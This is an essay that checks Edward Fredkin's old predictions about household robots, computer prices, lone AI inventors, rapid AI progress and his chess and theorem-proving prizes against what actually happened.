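Fredkin told the Caltech workshop that engineers could make a useful and economical household robot "almost immediately". It would vacuum and wash floors with standard attachments that it fetched from a special closet. The owner would teach it a room by attaching a handle and vacuuming the room with it, and the robot would later try to do roughly the same alone. If it missed a spot, the owner would reattach the handle and show it how to clean there. In time it would learn to take stray socks and towels to the laundry room. It could also call on "a big computer downtown" when necessary.

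He put the price of a robot at $25,000 (roughly $150,000 in today's money) if the manufacturer planned to make about 250,000 to start with. He guessed that about a million people would buy one, because there were at least a million big houses and a robot would cost less than a servant. Later the price might fall to $10,000, and many families would then choose a robot over a second car. He expected a market of over a trillion dollars across 30 years and thought that estimate was conservative.

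A million robots at $25,000 each come to $25 billion, or 2.5% of a trillion dollars. Manufacturers would have had to sell nearly 100 million more at $10,000 each by 2005 to make up the rest. The trillion-dollar figure therefore depended almost entirely on the comparison with second cars, which Fredkin offered as a guess.

The first robot vacuum to sell widely, iRobot's Roomba, came out in 2002 at about $200. It arrived 27 years after Fredkin said "almost immediately" and cost less than a hundredth of the price he gave. He was right that people would want a machine to clean their floors, but the Roomba could not pick up objects such as socks. At $200 each, five billion would have to be sold to bring in a trillion dollars.

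In Fredkin's defence, he was predicting what engineers could do if a company committed to mass production, and none did. But the robots of the time give little reason to think such an effort would have worked. In a study of past AI forecasts, Muehlhauser (2016) quotes a historian as saying that Shakey, the Stanford Research Institute's robot, "could barely negotiate straight corridors". He also cites a 1978 article in which John McCarthy put domestic robots "anywhere from five to 500 years away". McCarthy's range is too wide to be much use, but it reflected what people knew at the time more fairly than Fredkin's prediction did.

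Fredkin also misjudged which chores would be hard. He expected setting the table and washing the dishes to be difficult, but said that making beds "actually isn't that hard". Fifty years later, robots that can make a bed are still rare. Sheets are floppy and lie differently each time, which makes them much harder for robots to handle than for people.

His other dated forecast was that autonomous machines would be "doing things beyond our expectations" in 20 to 25 years, so between 1995 and 2000. That is too vague to judge, since he didn't say what people expected. He was more specific in predicting that everything people built would have some ability to look after itself, for instance by noticing that it was overheating or that a bearing needed oil. This was a good forecast, since by 2000 new cars routinely monitored their own engines and reported faults.

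Fredkin hoped that such machines would help poor countries, where few people had grown up with machinery. He said a tractor that could "pretty much take care of itself" would be revolutionary there. But even if a tractor could report a worn bearing, someone would still need a new bearing and the skill to fit it.

### The price of a computer

In the 1979 interview, Fredkin compared a five-dollar machine with a five-million-dollar one from twenty years earlier, which implied a millionfold fall in price, or a halving every year.

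The prices he recalled elsewhere do not support this. He told the Computer History Museum that in the late 1950s he ordered an LGP-30, a desk-sized computer, for $50,000. A millionfold fall would have cut the price of an equally good machine to five cents by the late 1970s. Five dollars could then buy at most a processor chip, without memory, a keyboard or a power supply, and a complete home computer cost several hundred dollars. Even if $500 had bought a better machine than the old five-million-dollar one, which is a generous assumption, the price would have fallen ten-thousandfold, or by half every year and a half.

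Memory prices give another check. Fredkin recalled that IBM charged a dollar a bit around 1960. Greenspun remembers that the VAX 11/780, the computer everyone at MIT wanted in about 1980, had 8 megabytes of memory and cost about $500,000. Eight megabytes is about 67 million bits, which would have cost $67 million at IBM's old price. Memory had therefore become at least 130 times cheaper in about twenty years, or one halving every three years. The true fall was larger, because the $500,000 also paid for the rest of the computer, but a factor of 130 is far short of a million.

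So the example was exaggerated, probably for effect, but it was a much better guide to the following decades. Greenspun compares the VAX with Nvidia's DGX H100, an AI computer that sold in 2023 for about the same nominal price. By his figures, it performs 32 billion times as many operations a second. That is 35 doublings in 43 years, or one every 15 months. The comparison overstates the newer machine's advantage, since a VAX instruction and the simple arithmetic of an AI chip are different kinds of work. Even so, Fredkin's yearly halving was only a little too fast.

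### The lone inventor

Fredkin expected cheap computers to let one gifted person, perhaps a kid, develop AI in private. Greenspun recalls him making a similar argument in a conversation in about 1980. Greenspun had said that the computers of the day were a thousand times too weak, and Fredkin replied that a VAX might already be powerful enough for full AI if someone discovered the secret. Fredkin wanted computers and AI research to be licensed, "because a kid in Brazil might discover a way to build an artificial intelligence". He argued that the kid could use it to forecast share prices and soon become richer and more powerful than anyone else alive.

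Greenspun wrote this down more than forty years after the conversation. Much of it is believable. The kid sounds like the one in the 1979 interview, and Brazil is a natural choice for Fredkin, who according to Wolfram had planned to move there in 1961. The remark about licensing is harder to accept, because Fredkin told McCorduck that licensing computers "never was practical". He may have changed his mind, or thought licensing desirable but hopeless, or Greenspun may have remembered only part of what Fredkin said. Anyone who cites Fredkin as an early supporter of licensing AI should also quote his printed remark to McCorduck.

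Together, the two conversations imply a rough date. If a VAX was powerful enough for full AI and its price halved every year, ten halvings would have brought it down to about $500 by 1990, which a paper boy with earnings like the young Fredkin's could have afforded. There is no sign that he ever did this sum, so 1990 can't be attributed to him as a prediction, but his assumptions can still be tested. Ordinary home computers overtook the VAX in speed and memory during the 1990s, a few years behind this schedule. Enormous numbers of people have owned one since, and none has turned it into a full AI. The simplest explanation is that a VAX was far too weak, though there could still be a secret that everyone has missed.

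Greenspun concludes that he and Fredkin were both wrong. He had asked for a thousandfold improvement, and the Nvidia home-computer graphics card he uses for comparison is, by his figures, about 30 million times faster than a VAX. A reader of his post recalled sceptics arguing that if speed were the only problem, researchers should be able to build a computer that was very intelligent but slow. In principle they could, but the VAX would need about a thousand years to do what the DGX H100 does in one second, and companies train their strongest models on thousands of such machines for weeks or months. In 1980, an idea that needed that much computing would have looked like a failure to anyone who tried it.

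McCarthy came closer than Fredkin when he joked that AI would take "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. Muehlhauser found the joke in a 1977 article. Fredkin also said AI would need an Einstein, but he left out the Manhattan Project. AI ended up needing far more large-scale, organized effort than McCarthy allowed for.

Fredkin was wrong to call AI research's dependence on big laboratories "only a temporary phase". Government grants did become less important, but companies replaced them with much larger sums. Training one of the strongest models now costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more, which ordinary individuals cannot afford.

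Fredkin was closer to the truth about who could get hold of AI. Several companies publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run, and the smaller ones work on a good home computer. A kid can therefore have a capable AI in private without inventing anything. Falling prices also let individuals afford more computing. If the price halves every 15 months, computing that costs $100 million today would cost $1,000 in about twenty years. Any given level of AI may therefore require a large laboratory only temporarily, though the strongest systems of the day still require one. Fredkin's warning about private misuse holds up better than his warning about a secret inventor who builds AI first.

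### Progress in hours

Fredkin also told McCorduck that once artificial intelligences started getting smart, they would do in hours what had taken people tens of thousands of years. To test this prediction, we have to decide when machines started getting smart.

Fredkin feared that when machines "start getting smart", a laboratory such as Stanford's might find itself with immense power "all of a sudden". If machines count as smart once they can converse fluently and answer difficult questions, they had started by the early 2020s, and the forecast was wrong. AI has improved very quickly since then, but over months and years, and several companies have stayed close to one another. No laboratory has suddenly gained immense power. If machines only count as smart when they can do all of AI research without people, the forecast has not yet been tested, because people still direct that research,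 although AI systems do a growing share of it. Fredkin's wording fits the easier standard better. Anyone who defends the forecast by the harder standard should say in advance what would meet it, because otherwise the forecast could never be shown to be wrong.

Even then, Fredkin's estimate of hours would be doubtful, because thinking is only part of research. People also wait for experiments to run, for factories to make chips and for computers to train models. Suppose thinking takes nine-tenths of the time a discovery needs. A machine that thought ten million times faster would cut that part to almost nothing, but the remaining tenth would take as long as before, so the discovery would still take about a tenth of the original time. To get the full speed-up Fredkin imagined, the machine would have to eliminate almost all of the waiting.

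Choosing better experiments, or replacing them with calculation, might avoid much of the waiting. Mathematics needs little waiting anyway. So waiting limits progress much less in some subjects than in others, and it doesn't rule out a rise fast enough to be dangerous. An advance that took people ten years would take one year at ten times the speed, which would still leave governments little time to respond.

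### The prizes

The Fredkin Prize of 1980 offered $100,000 for the first computer to beat a world chess champion. Carnegie Mellon University administered it, and the interest on the money paid for smaller prizes and competitions. Computers could already beat more than 99% of players when Kristof (1982) asked experts how long it would take, in *Computers near supremacy across the chessboard*. Hans Berliner, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon and a former world champion of correspondence chess, guessed it would happen in about 1990. Robert Hyatt, who programmed the computer that was then Mississippi's state champion, said it would probably happen within 20 years. The grandmaster Edmar Mednis said it would never happen, because good chess depended on intuitions that nobody could turn into fixed rules. He compared the last step to asking a four-minute miler to run the mile in two minutes.

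In 1988 the computer Deep Thought won the $10,000 intermediate prize, which Time magazine describes as an award for the first computer to achieve a grandmaster rating. IBM's Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997. Its creators, Feng Hsu, Murray Campbell and A. Joseph Hoane Jr., shared the $100,000 prize, according to the Los Angeles Times' *IBM Deep Blue Team Gets $100,000 Prize*. Hyatt's prediction was right, Berliner's was seven years too early, and Mednis's was wrong.

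Kristof does not quote Fredkin, and no forecast by Fredkin of when someone would win the prize has been found. He put up the money, which suggests that he thought a computer could win, but he set no deadline, so the prize was not a prediction about timing. The prize also had little bearing on his larger worries. Muehlhauser notes that some of the first AI researchers had believed that a program able to play great chess would reveal the core of human thought. Deep Blue played great chess but could do nothing else. Hsu reminded people worried by the result that "a computer is a tool". That was true of Deep Blue, which had none of the independent goals that Fredkin had warned McCorduck about.

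Fredkin's foundation also funded prizes for computer programs that prove theorems. The largest, the Leibniz Prize, was for a "substantial" theorem proved with a computer playing a major role. According to the American Mathematical Society's *Automatic Theorem Proving Prizes*, the work had to be good enough to compete for the society's established prizes or even a Fields Medal, and the program had to be more than an assistant. The foundation gave smaller awards to researchers such as Hao Wang and J. Alan Robinson, but nobody won the Leibniz Prize, and it lapsed when the funding ended.

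### No date for human-level AI

Fredkin is not known to have given a date for human-level AI. In his survey of time-sharing in the magazine Computers and Automation (1963), he wrote that many computer people had realised in the 1950s that computers "would eventually think". In the closing section, he called AI a next step in evolution and predicted that after its rise, human intellectual skills would no longer be much use for solving problems. The only hint about timing is the heading, "The Big Picture of the Far Future".

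Fredkin took up the idea of a partnership between people and computers from his mentor J. C. R. Licklider, but left out Licklider's timing estimates. The survey cites a 1960 paper in which Licklider reported an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own until 1980. Licklider expected people and computers to work as partners for 15 years before then, but he allowed that the period might turn out to be 10 years or 500.

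Others were less careful about dates. In 1959 Good guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or between about 1972 and 1989. By 1970 he had moved to 1994, give or take ten years. Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved within a generation. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, while 42% thought it would take more than 50. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, partly because earlier forecasts had failed. Leaving out the year was therefore normal by the time of the 1979 interview, and Fredkin's doing so does not show that he agreed with the cautious group.

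Fredkin told McCorduck that the necessary hardware would be available to anybody "pretty soon", and Greenspun recalls him saying that a VAX might already be enough. Both remarks suggest he thought AI could come much earlier than it did, but they are about hardware. He said the arrival of AI depended on someone having the right idea, and he never tried to predict when that would happen.
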